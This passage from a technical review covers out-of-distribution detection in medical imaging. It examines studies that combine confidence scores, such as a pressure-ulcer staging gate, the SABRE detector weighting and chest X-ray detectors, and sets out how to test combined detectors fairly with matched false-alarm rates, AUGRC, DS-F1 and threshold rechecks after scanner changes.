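Han and colleagues studied a phone app in use at a South Korean hospital. One network finds possible pressure ulcers in a photograph and draws a box around each, and a second network assigns each box a stage from 1 to 4. The second network has no output for "not a pressure ulcer", so it assigns a stage even when the first has drawn a box on healthy skin. For the staging network, pressure ulcers are ID and healthy skin is OOD, so staging healthy skin is a miss and rejecting an ulcer is a false alarm.

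The app gave a stage to 269 of 1,138 images of normal skin, or 23.6%. Its staging confidence was little help in finding these errors, because the softmax probability on the wrongly drawn boxes averaged 80% and was above 90% for 44% of them.

To catch these errors, Han and colleagues added a gate, a third network that filters the boxes before staging. They trained it to accept ulcers and reject other image regions. Many of the training examples for rejection were mistakes the app's wound detector had made on photographs of arms, feet and faces, or on red or round objects such as tomatoes and roses. With the gate, the number of normal skin images that received a stage fell from 269 to 54, or 4.7% of all normal skin images.

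The confidence scores were compared with the wound detector at an equal number of false alarms, so each score had to accept as many of the 107 true ulcers as the detector found.

| Score used to reject boxes | Normal skin given a stage, 102 ulcers accepted | Normal skin given a stage, 106 ulcers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 17.2% | 20.9% |
| Entropy | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Gate | 2.6% | 4.2% |

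The gate performs far better than softmax or entropy at both settings. Han and colleagues set the thresholds on the same ulcers they used for testing, which slightly inflates the results for all three scores. They didn't combine the gate with softmax or entropy, so we don't know whether adding staging confidence would improve the gate's results.

Raising the wound detector's minimum confidence from 0.20 to 0.40 cut the number of normal skin images given a stage from 269 to 141, but on a larger set of photographs it also cut the number of ulcers found from 280 to 254 out of 311. The gate removed more of the errors than this stricter threshold did and rejected far fewer ulcers.

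At its normal threshold of 0.70, the gate rejected one of 107 true ulcers, a Stage 3 lesion. The paper also shows a rejected Stage 1 lesion from the original test set. Han and colleagues later excluded that image because a related file appeared in the gate's development data, but they kept the case in their safety review. The two lesions had gate scores of 0.07 and 0.05, so sending borderline cases to a nurse wouldn't have caught either. The app doesn't show rejected boxes, so users could take the missing stage to mean there is no ulcer.

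The real false-alarm rate may be higher, because all 94 ulcer photographs in the main test were also in the wound detector's training data. The ulcer photographs came from the hospital and the normal skin photographs from a public collection, so the gate may partly recognise the source of a photograph instead of the wound.

A separate network may not be necessary. When Han and colleagues retrained the wound detector with 533 of the ulcer-free images, the number of normal skin images in which it drew a box fell from 268 to 62, and it found 106 of 110 ulcers instead of 107. Retraining without those images increased the number of normal skin images with a box to 321. The examples of what to reject therefore seem to matter more than whether a separate network learns from them.

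### Two useful scores that nobody combined

Güneş trained a small state-space model to classify organs in CT images of 28 by 28 pixels. This type of model reads an image as a sequence of patches and updates an internal state after each one. Güneş gave the parameters that control these updates a learned variance and used a linear approximation to carry it forward through the model. This gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limits in what the model has learned. The estimate takes one pass through the network, while the Monte Carlo dropout it was compared with takes 30.

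The OOD images were bowel tissue and skin lesions, shrunk to the same size and converted to greyscale. The last column is an estimate, not taken from the paper, of the AUROC of a standardised sum, assuming that both scores are normally distributed and uncorrelated within each group.

| OOD images | Softmax | Epistemic uncertainty | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 88.1% | 73.3% | about 90% |
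| Skin lesions | 77.6% | 97.8% | about 97% |

Softmax was better on tissue and epistemic uncertainty was better on skin. If the estimate is right, the sum of the two scores would be close to the better one on both, so a hospital wouldn't need to know which kind of image to expect. The estimate assumes that the two scores are uncorrelated, which is reasonable for the ID images, where Güneş measured a correlation of 0.02. The correlation hasn't been measured for the OOD images, and both scores could miss the same ones.

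Güneş acknowledges that the epistemic score's calculation reduces the input at each stage to a single average, so the score largely reflects how strong the input is overall. Skin photographs might stand out from CT images just because they are brighter. Average brightness would have been a useful comparison, since measuring it doesn't require a network.

The score also varies between training runs. It averaged 0.87, 1.03 and 0.07 in three runs with different random seeds, so a threshold from one run wouldn't work for another. The published AUROCs don't show whether the ranking of images is more stable.

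Adding the two scores equally could also make the system worse at detecting its own errors. On a skin-lesion classifier of the same design, epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of 37% for detecting errors, compared with 71% for softmax. On chest X-rays, the AUROCs were 44% and 83%. A rule such as SIRC, in which the second score affects the result only when it is extreme, would probably suit this pair better than a sum.

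### A reversed score

The *SABRE* experiments on colorectal tissue show how much one poor detector can worsen the combined result. They used small patches of stained tissue to test a general-purpose network that matches images with text. The ID patches were fat, muscle, normal bowel lining, tumour and the connective tissue around tumours. The OOD patches were debris, mucus and lymphocytes, a type of immune cell.

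Nine detectors scored every patch. On the validation images, softmax had an AUROC of 29.9%, so it usually rated familiar tissue as more unusual than unfamiliar tissue. Three other detectors, based on the network's output or on matching with text, also fell below 50%. The remaining five, based mainly on distances between features, had AUROCs of 75.1% to 79.6%, with Mahalanobis the highest.

Softmax contains some information here, because reversing the score would give an AUROC of 70.1%. But on one set of everyday photographs, the same score had an AUROC of 87.9%, and reversing it would lower that to 12.1%. Users would have to check the score on local images to know whether to reverse it.

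It's hard to tell how far this result applies to an ordinary tissue classifier. The paper's supplement describes softmax once as the output of a layer trained on the tissue classes and once as the similarity between a patch and the written class names. If the second description is correct, the reversal may come from a poor match between tissue and text.

On the test images, the best single detector had an AUROC of 79.9%. A plain average of all nine had only 68.6%, because some scores were reversed, tending to be lower for OOD patches than for ID ones, and cancelled part of the signal. For example, an OOD patch at the 95th percentile for distance and the 20th for softmax averages 57.5, which is lower than the average for an ID patch at the 60th percentile for both.

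*SABRE* deals with this by weighting each detector according to its AUROC on a calibration set, written as a fraction $A_m$:

$$w_m = \max(0,\; 2A_m - 1)$$

A detector with an AUROC of 79.6% gets a weight of 0.59, and one at or below 50% gets zero. If the calibration results matched the validation results, the five distance-based scores would have weights between 0.50 and 0.59, and the other four would have weights of zero. The weights therefore mainly determine which scores are included. With these weights, the pool of nine reached 78.7%, which recovered nearly all of the loss but didn't beat the best detector alone.

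The full system uses language models to choose up to three detectors for each image. The table shows its AUROC (%) on the test images with two encoders, which are the networks that produce the features. In each test, the best single detector is the one with the highest AUROC.

| Encoder | Tissue | Equal weights | Calibrated weights | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Bowel | 51.8 | 76.3 | 79.6 |
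| ViT-B/16 | Bowel, other scanners | 52.1 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Stomach | 45.7 | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | Bowel | 71.1 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | Bowel, other scanners | 75.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | Stomach | 55.5 | 56.2 | 60.7 |

Calibration helped every time, but the system beat the best single detector in only one test, by 1.1 points. The sampling error for an AUROC near 80% is about four points either way with 250 ID and 250 OOD patches, so that gain could easily be chance. The paper describes the system as a way to match the best detector without knowing in advance which one it is.

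The standard calibration set has 150 labelled local patches. Half are OOD, and these contain the same kinds of tissue as the test set, so the calibration set can't show how the weights would perform on an unexpected kind of image.

Fifty labelled patches were enough to rule out the four reversed scores, and the system then reached 78.1%. With 200 patches it reached 72.0%, so more labels didn't steadily improve it. A small sample can reveal a strong reversal but can't reliably rank the good detectors. With 25 ID and 25 OOD patches, a detector no better than chance can easily have a measured AUROC anywhere from 34% to 66%.

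A hospital with those labels could also simply use the detector with the highest AUROC on them. The main comparisons in *SABRE* don't include this option, but it might do just as well, since all five distance-based scores were within five points of one another on the validation images.

Changing the encoder made a bigger difference than combining scores. With an encoder trained on biomedical images and text, the best single detector reached 93.6% on the same bowel tissue, 14 points more than with ViT-B/16. The full system reached 92.5% with the biomedical encoder.

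A reversed score can also spoil a fixed combination, as the energy term in ViM did on frames with moderate surgical smoke.

### Several versions of the same score

Once calibration has removed the reversed scores, the weighted pool in *SABRE* does not beat its best single detector, probably because the remaining detectors are so similar that averaging them adds little. Four of the five are the paper's own variations on Mahalanobis distance, with an added term for how well a caption of the image matches the known classes. The rank correlations between those four range from 0.72 to 0.99 across the paper's experiments.

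This may also explain why the choice of detectors hardly mattered, since choosing carefully can't add much when the useful detectors are nearly interchangeable. With the same weights, detectors chosen at random gave an AUROC of 76.6%, compared with 76.3% for those the language models chose.

The state-space model estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which is meant to measure noise in the image itself, as well as epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate was about 0.67 for every CT, tissue and skin image, so its AUROC was exactly 50%. Güneş also tested the total of the two uncertainties, and its AUROCs were identical to those of epistemic uncertainty alone, because adding a constant doesn't change how the images rank.

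A developer can detect both problems without any OOD images by calculating the correlation between the two scores on ID images and checking that neither score is constant. A very high correlation is a good reason to look for a different second detector.

### Near-OOD images that neither score catches

In *SABRE*, every detector in the pool failed on the stomach tissue. With ViT-B/16, the validation AUROCs ranged from 39.9% to 54.2%. No weighting of the scores can separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images if none of the scores differs between them, and calibration only raised the system's performance to chance.

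The pressure-ulcer gate had the same problem with diabetic foot ulcers, which are also open wounds but have a different cause, so pressure-ulcer stages don't apply to them. The gate accepted 122 (83%) of the 147 diabetic foot ulcers that the wound detector correctly located.

Rejecting an image if either the gate flagged it or its staging confidence was low would still have missed many of these wounds. The average staging confidence (softmax probability) on the accepted foot ulcers was 90.5%, higher than on the boxes that the app drew on normal skin.

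The gate's architecture doesn't seem to be the cause. Han and colleagues trained three new gates with different network designs, which accepted 102, 133 and 114 of the 147 foot ulcers. All three had learned to separate ulcers from healthy skin and household objects, and a foot ulcer looks much more like a pressure ulcer than like either. Training on examples of other wounds, labelled by cause, would probably help more than adding another score.

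Combining scores can help even on near-OOD images. In the endoscopy results, each score separated healthy from diseased images moderately well, and their sum did better than either one. But even the best method on GastroVision missed 52% of the OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

### A first score that is already enough

At the other extreme, the OOD images may be so different that one detector catches nearly all of them. Almughamisi and colleagues trained a classifier to find 14 abnormalities on chest X-rays, then gave it 400 limb X-rays, as might happen if someone uploaded the wrong file.

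The system used four scores: the largest predicted probability, the average entropy of the predictions, the energy, and a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features. Each score had a threshold that flagged about 5% of a set of 400 chest X-rays, and the system combined the four with the "either" rule. No limb X-rays were used to set the thresholds.

The combination caught all 400 limb X-rays, and the paper describes the false-alarm rate as low. But each of the four scores separated the two groups well on its own, and Mahalanobis did best. The paper evaluates the single scores by AUROC and similar measures, but evaluates the combination by its errors at one set of thresholds, so it isn't clear whether the combination caught any image that Mahalanobis alone would have missed.

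One foot X-ray shows how the scores overlap. The classifier labeled it "No finding", the label for a healthy chest. The largest class probability was 0.54, well below the threshold of 0.77. The energy and the Mahalanobis distance also crossed their thresholds, so any one of these three scores would have been enough to flag the image. Only entropy did not cross its threshold.

Extra scores still add false alarms in such cases. With four thresholds, each set to flag 5% of ID images, the "either" rule can flag from 5% to 20% of them, and would flag 18.5% if the scores were independent. The real rate is probably lower, because three of the scores use the same outputs and are likely to flag many of the same ID images. If Mahalanobis already caught every limb X-ray, the other scores would add false alarms without detecting any more X-rays.

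Detectors for segmentation networks, which outline structures rather than name a diagnosis, can leave equally little room for improvement. Graham and colleagues' density detector separated head CT perfectly from the other kinds of scan, so a second detector could have helped only with subtler changes, such as the flipped head scans.

When one score perfectly separates limb X-rays from chest X-rays, the test is too easy to show whether a chest X-ray system would benefit from a second score. Chest X-rays that show a pacemaker or come from a new scanner would be a more useful test.

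## How should a combined detector be tested?

Some of the medical studies in the last section chose their settings using OOD images like those in the test, and one used OOD images so unusual that a single score separated them easily. A fair test avoids both problems by fixing its choices in this order:

1. Split the images by patient and site. Each patient's images go into only one of the training, validation and test sets, and at least one hospital contributes only to the test set. Two scans of the same patient look alike, so a distance score will find a test scan too familiar if the network trained on that patient's other scans. The test would then understate the false alarms.

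2. Fix every setting on the validation set. This includes the layer for a distance score, the weights, the rule for joining the scores and the thresholds. For the combination, run the whole rule on the validation ID images and adjust it until it flags the permitted share, such as 5%.

3. Hold out whole types of OOD image. If any OOD images helped to choose the settings, the test needs types that weren't among them. With rulers, ink, colour charts and gel bubbles, for example, a developer can tune on three types, test on the fourth and repeat until each type has had its turn.

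4. Run the confidence score alone, the second detector alone, the best single detector and the combination on the same test images. All four need the same false-alarm rate, because a system that flags more images will catch more. "Best" here means best on the validation data, since a hospital can't pick its detector by looking at future results.

5. Report the catches for each type of OOD image separately, with an interval for the gain. Berger and colleagues found that the performance of some methods varied drastically between OOD tasks, and an average over types depends on how many images of each type the developer happened to collect.

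Two simple controls make the result easier to interpret. One replaces the second detector with random noise, as De la Jara and colleagues did, and the other replaces it with the softmax score from a second training run. A useful second detector should do better than either control.

Thresholds chosen on the validation set won't flag exactly 5% of the ID test images. If one system flags 4% and another 6%, part of any difference in how many OOD images they catch comes from the thresholds. A study should report the rates it observed and also compare the systems after resetting each one's thresholds to flag exactly 5% of the ID test images. The reset uses no OOD images, so it doesn't tune any system to the ones in the test.

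### An interval for the gain

In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the first detector caught 64% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate and the "either" pair caught 77%. Suppose a test with 200 OOD images gives the same rates, so the first detector catches 128 images and the pair catches 154. The pair catches 38 images that the first detector misses, but it misses 12 that the first detector catches, because the pair uses stricter thresholds.

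Only those 50 images distinguish the two systems. If the pair gains $b$ images and loses $c$ out of $n$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{50 - 3.4}}{200} = 3.4\%.$$

The 95% interval for the 13-point gain is about 6 to 20 points. It would be about 4 to 22 points if the analyst treated the two catch rates as coming from different sets of images.

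Both intervals assume that the images are independent. If the 200 images came from 40 patients, five from each, and the differences between the systems had a correlation of 0.5 within a patient, the variance would be three times as large. The paired interval would then run from about 1 to 25 points, so the gain could be negligible.

A bootstrap by patient accounts for this without an estimate of the correlation. The tester draws 40 patients at random, allowing repeats, keeps all of each patient's images, and records the difference between the two catch rates on this new sample. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval.

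Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, compared 13 confidence scores on the same 500 bootstrap samples of each test set, so the comparisons were paired. They then applied a significance test to the 500 results and corrected it for the number of comparisons. However, the analyst chooses how many samples to draw, and with enough samples almost any difference will be significant in this kind of test. A confidence interval for the size of the difference doesn't have this problem.

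Resampling also can't show how much the result would change if the developer retrained the classifier. Traub and colleagues averaged most of their results over five training runs, and a test of a combined detector should do something similar.

### What AUROC hides at a working threshold

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but catch very different numbers of OOD images at a given threshold. Suppose detector A perfectly separates half of the OOD images from ID images but can't distinguish the other half at all. Detector B's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for OOD and ID images, but are moderately higher on average for OOD images. Both have an AUROC of 75%.

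| False-alarm rate | OOD images caught by A | OOD images caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 24.5% |
| 20% | 60% | 54% |
| 40% | 70% | 76% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, A detects more than twice as many OOD images as B. B detects more only at thresholds that flag more than about 27% of ID images, which few hospitals would tolerate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a combined detector can improve it without detecting more OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate. A's average also combines a 100% detection rate on one type of OOD image with a 5% rate on the other, which is why the protocol includes results by type.

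AUROC for OOD detection also leaves out the classifier's mistakes on ID images, and another summary measure may rank the same detectors in the opposite order. In the simulation by Franc and colleagues, the density ratio had a higher AUROC than expected loss, 88% to 76%. But expected loss scored higher on OSCR, 86% to 82%, which also counts whether the accepted ID images get the right label. Yet expected loss alone couldn't meet the limits set for the simulation. For someone who needed a system within those limits, the error rates at that setting would have been more informative than either summary.

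### What the gain means for the workload

Catch rates are easier to judge as numbers of images. If 10,000 images arrive and 1% of them, or 100, are OOD, a 5% false-alarm rate on the other 9,900 produces 495 false alarms.

| System | OOD images caught | OOD images missed | False alarms | Flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 64 | 36 | 495 | 11% |
| Pair, same false-alarm rate | 77 | 23 | 495 | 13% |
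| Pair, thresholds left unchanged | 87 | 13 | 965 | 8% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the pair catches 13 more OOD images. About 13% of the images it flags are OOD. Leaving the thresholds unchanged would catch another 10 OOD images but add 470 false alarms. If only 0.1% of images were OOD, the pair would catch only about one more per 10,000 images at the matched false-alarm rate, and fewer than 2% of the images it flagged would be OOD.

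A percentage calculated from the accepted images can make the same gain look trivial. Franc and colleagues define precision as the share of accepted images that are ID:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\phi}{(1-\pi)\,\phi + \pi\rho}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of all images that are OOD, $\phi$ is the share of ID images accepted and $\rho$ is the share of OOD images accepted. The pair raises precision only from 99.6% to 99.8%, although it reduces missed OOD images by more than a third. If a report gives the four counts, the hospital can decide what matters.

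### Selective risk and coverage

When a system also has to reject its own mistakes, the usual measures are coverage, the share of predictions it accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among those accepted predictions. If a system accepts 80 of 100 predictions and 4 of those 80 are wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%.

Changing the threshold changes both coverage and selective risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over all coverages. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that on a finite test set, the AURC is the plain average of the error rates for the most confident prediction, the two most confident, and so on up to the full set. A lower AURC is better.

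Traub and colleagues argue that this average gives too much weight to confident mistakes. If the most confident prediction is wrong, the error rate is 100% when one prediction is accepted, at least 50% when two are accepted and at least 33% when three are. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, not just the accepted ones, and call the result the generalised risk. The AUGRC is the average of this risk over all coverages.

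Three invented scores illustrate the difference. Each ranks the same ten predictions, two of which are wrong. The table lists the positions of the two errors in each ranking, with position 1 the most confident. AUROC here measures failure detection, or how well each score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

| Score | Positions of the errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 10 | 50% | 30.3% | 11% |
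| Second | 5 and 6 | 50% | 14.9% | 11% |
| Third | 4 and 5 | 37.5% | 19.4% | 13% |

The first two scores rank the errors equally well overall, but the first has twice the AURC because of one very confident error. The third ranks the errors worse than the first but has a better AURC. AUGRC is the same for the first two scores and worse for the third.

For a large test set and a classifier with accuracy $a$, AUGRC has a simple formula:

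$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

With an accuracy of 80%, AUGRC is 10% if the score is random and 2% if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The ten-image averages in the table are one percentage point higher than the formula gives because the steps between coverages are large. Better accuracy and better ranking both lower AUGRC, so a method can't do well just because its mistakes are easy to find.

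When Traub and colleagues switched from AURC to AUGRC, the three best of their 13 scores changed on five of six datasets. In one case, AURC rated a method above another that had higher accuracy and better ranking, because the better method had made a few very confident errors. The images it misclassified were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Medical labels can be disputed too, so a few doubtful diagnoses could decide an AURC comparison.

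Like AUROC, AUGRC has the weakness of averaging over thresholds a hospital would never use. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only the relevant range of coverages. For a system whose threshold is already fixed, they recommend the ordinary selective risk because it gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong.

### Testing all causes of failure together

Researchers have often studied detecting wrong diagnoses and detecting unfamiliar images as separate problems, with separate tests. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue against this because both kinds of method are meant to stop people from relying on wrong answers. Separate tests leave out competing methods from the other field and cover only some of the ways a classifier fails in use. OOD tests also give a method credit for flagging unfamiliar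 images that the classifier gets right.

One study tested confidence scores on familiar images, corrupted images, and images from new sources or classes, and counted the classifier's errors on all of them. It also evaluated the classifier and the score together, because some methods change how the network learns and can make it less accurate. Plain softmax did best overall, and methods designed for OOD detection beat it mainly on far-OOD images.

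There is a strong argument for including the classifier's ordinary mistakes when testing a combined detector. Adding a distance score could flag more images with rulers but also displace a softmax flag that would have stopped a wrong diagnosis, and a test that covers only OOD detection would miss that lost flag.

Anthony and Kamnitsas object that failure detection also rewards a system for accepting answers that are right only because of an artefact. Suppose a classifier is right on 70 of 100 images with rulers, and 20 of those 70 correct answers depend on the ruler. A system that accepts the 70 and rejects the other 30 gets a perfect score for failure detection, although many of the 20 could become wrong at another hospital.

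Neither way of counting is enough for images with artefacts, so a test should divide each type of OOD image by whether the system accepted it and whether the diagnosis was right. If the testers can edit the artefact out, as Anthony and Kamnitsas did, they should also count how many accepted diagnoses change when it is removed. The two ways of counting don't conflict for images from new classes, because every diagnosis of those images is wrong.

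### Measures for two scores and two thresholds

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes two joint measures for the two-threshold design described earlier, in which one score is used to detect OOD images and the other to detect mistakes. Its opening example shows why joint measures might help. One way of training a classifier on small photographs gave better detection of handwritten digits, while ordinary training gave a better ranking of the classifier's own mistakes. Separate tests couldn't show which classifier was better overall, but the ordinarily trained one scored better on the joint measures.

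The first measure, DS-F1, is named after "double scoring". Precision here is the share of accepted images that are ID and correctly diagnosed, a stricter definition than Franc and colleagues use. Recall is the share of all ID images that the system accepts and diagnoses correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds gives on the test images.

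Suppose a test has 1,000 ID images and 100 OOD images. The system accepts 900 ID images, of which 850 have the right diagnosis, and 30 OOD images. Precision is 850/930, or 91%, recall is 85%, and

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 850}{930 + 1000} = 88\%.$$

The second measure, DS-AURC, counts each accepted OOD image as an error, so the selective risk in this example is 80/930, or 8.6%. Coverage still includes only ID images and is 90%. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level.

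Both measures depend on how many OOD images the test contains. With 1,000 OOD images instead of 100, the same system would accept 300 of them, its selective risk would rise to 29%, and its F1 would fall to 77%. A system may therefore have a lower F1 on one OOD collection than on another just because the first collection is larger.

The experiments used everyday photographs. The main tests paired softmax with each of several other scores. The table gives F1 (%) for softmax alone and for the best pair on each set.

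| Classifier | Near-OOD: softmax | Near-OOD: best pair | Far-OOD: softmax | Far-OOD: best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.42 | 67.67 | 57.03 | 59.16 |
| DeiT-B | 70.55 | 70.70 | 79.05 | 79.60 |
| DINOv3 | 75.42 | 76.82 | 84.38 | 85.33 |

The paper concludes that a second score helps much more on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. Results for the first two classifiers support this. With ResNet-18, the best gain was 2.1 points on far-OOD images and only 0.25 on near-OOD images. But with DINOv3, a much larger network, the gain was larger on near-OOD images (1.4 points) than on far-OOD images (0.95 points). The DS-AURC results for DINOv3 are mixed. The best pair lowered DS-AURC from 16.8% to 14.6% on near-OOD images and from 4.8% to 3.9% on far-OOD images, so the far-OOD reduction was smaller in points but larger in proportion.

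Some of the gains from combining two scores also look smaller when compared with the better of the two alone. ReAct, for example, limits unusually strong activations before the last layer. On far-OOD images with ResNet-18, combining it with softmax raised F1 by 1.4 points over softmax alone, but by only 0.4 over ReAct alone. GRAM had the lowest F1 of all the scores when used alone, at 46.1%, yet it was the best one to combine with softmax. This suggests that a detector can be poor overall and still recognise images that softmax misses.

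Better training helped ResNet-18 more than any second score did. The paper's own recipe, SURE+, mixes and distorts training images and averages the network's weights over time, among other changes. With softmax as the only confidence score, SURE+ raised F1 to 70.67% on near-OOD images and 61.35% on far-OOD images. Part of that gain came from the classifier becoming more accurate, from 77.3% to 81.7%.

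### Why the pair cannot score lower

DS-F1 can never be lower than the best F1 from either score alone. Every single-score rule is also a two-score rule, with the other threshold set so low that all images pass. If $f(t_1,t_2)$ is the F1 with thresholds $t_1$ and $t_2$, then

$$\max_{t_1,\,t_2} f(t_1, t_2) \;\ge\; \max_{t_1} f(t_1, -\infty).$$

The search over pairs of thresholds includes every option in the search over single thresholds, and many more. The paper presents this as a guarantee that double scoring never makes the result worse, but the guarantee applies only to the images used to choose the thresholds, and it would hold there even if the second score were random noise.

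In the example with 930 accepted images, 80 were OOD or misdiagnosed. If each image received a random second score, the lowest score would have a 9% chance of belonging to one of those 80, in which case a threshold just above it would raise F1. The full search covers many other pairs, so it has many more chances to improve F1 by luck.

DS-AURC has the same bias, because it picks the lowest risk separately at each coverage. In the paper's results, pairing softmax with itself lowered the reported value slightly in every test, even though it adds no information. On far-OOD images with ResNet-18, for example, the value fell from 36.81% to 36.76%. The effect could be larger with two different scores, because they give the search more options.

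Another table in the paper contradicts the guarantee. Swapping which score finds OOD images and which finds mistakes doesn't change the images that pass both thresholds, so DS-F1 should stay the same. But near-OOD DS-F1 is 67.46% with ViM for OOD images and softmax for mistakes, and 47.25% with the roles reversed, which is well below softmax alone. The search may not have covered the range of ViM's values. Whatever the cause, the table can't support the paper's conclusion that ViM is a poor score for finding mistakes.

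A better test in the same paper used thresholds for softmax and ReAct that were set beforehand on validation photographs, with photographs from other classes as the OOD images. The test itself used handwritten digits, so a whole type of OOD image was held out, as step 3 requires. The table gives F1 (%) on the test images.

| Rule | Thresholds from validation | Best thresholds for the test images |
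|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With fixed thresholds, the pair beat the better single score by 1.1 points. The pair could have scored lower, which can't happen with DS-F1, so this gain is evidence that the second score helped. But choosing the pair's thresholds on the test images would have added 5.9 points, over five times as much as the second score did. The 1.1-point gain also comes from only one pair of scores and one new type of image, has no uncertainty interval, and was measured without matching the false-alarm rates of the pair and the single score.

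The thresholds transferred poorly. The softmax threshold for the pair was 0.927 on the validation images, but the best value on the test images was 0.371. The paper acknowledges that threshold selection needs more study. It suggests that developers could generate artificial images to represent possible changes, but doesn't test this idea.

### Rechecking thresholds after a change of scanner or site

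A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images at one hospital may flag a different share at another. Suppose, in the earlier example with normally distributed scores, that a new scanner shifts the scores of both ID and OOD images by half a standard deviation.

| Shift in all scores | False-alarm rate | OOD images caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 13% | 80% |
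| Down by half a standard deviation | 1.6% | 44% |

Staff would soon notice the upward shift, because false alarms would rise from 495 to about 1,250 in 10,000 images. The downward shift is more dangerous because the system would raise fewer false alarms, and so seem to have improved, while missing more than half of the OOD images.

Both scores in a combined detector can shift, but a new scanner may affect only one. In the "either" pair with a total false-alarm rate of 5%, an upward shift of half a standard deviation in the distance score alone would raise the total rate to 9.6%. Monitoring each detector's flags separately would show which threshold needs to change.

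Bungert and colleagues' medical results give indirect evidence that such changes matter. On chest X-rays, the average error rate among images accepted by softmax was 15.3% on familiar data and 23.1% on data from new sites. On cell microscopy, it rose from 13.3% to 32.4% when the images came from new experimental batches. These figures, from public datasets, are AURC values, which combine changes in the classifier's accuracy with changes in the score. They don't show what would have happened at one fixed threshold.

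Resetting the threshold may not be enough, because which score works better can also change. On the chest X-rays, averaging over dropout passes made the results worse when Bungert and colleagues darkened the images and better when they brightened them. A scanner with a different exposure setting could therefore change which score works better, as a change of hospital did in their skin-lesion tests. After changing scanners, a hospital should compare the combined detector with the single detectors again, as well as check the thresholds.

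To check the false-alarm rate, the hospital needs only images from the new scanner that someone has confirmed are ordinary. If 500 such images produce between about 16 and 35 flags, the result is consistent with a 5% rate. The 9.6% rate in the example would produce about 48. Checking the catch rate is harder because it requires OOD images from the new scanner, but staff can create some, for instance by photographing skin with a ruler in view or scanning a test object. Until both checks are complete, the hospital can run the detector in the background and have a person review every image.
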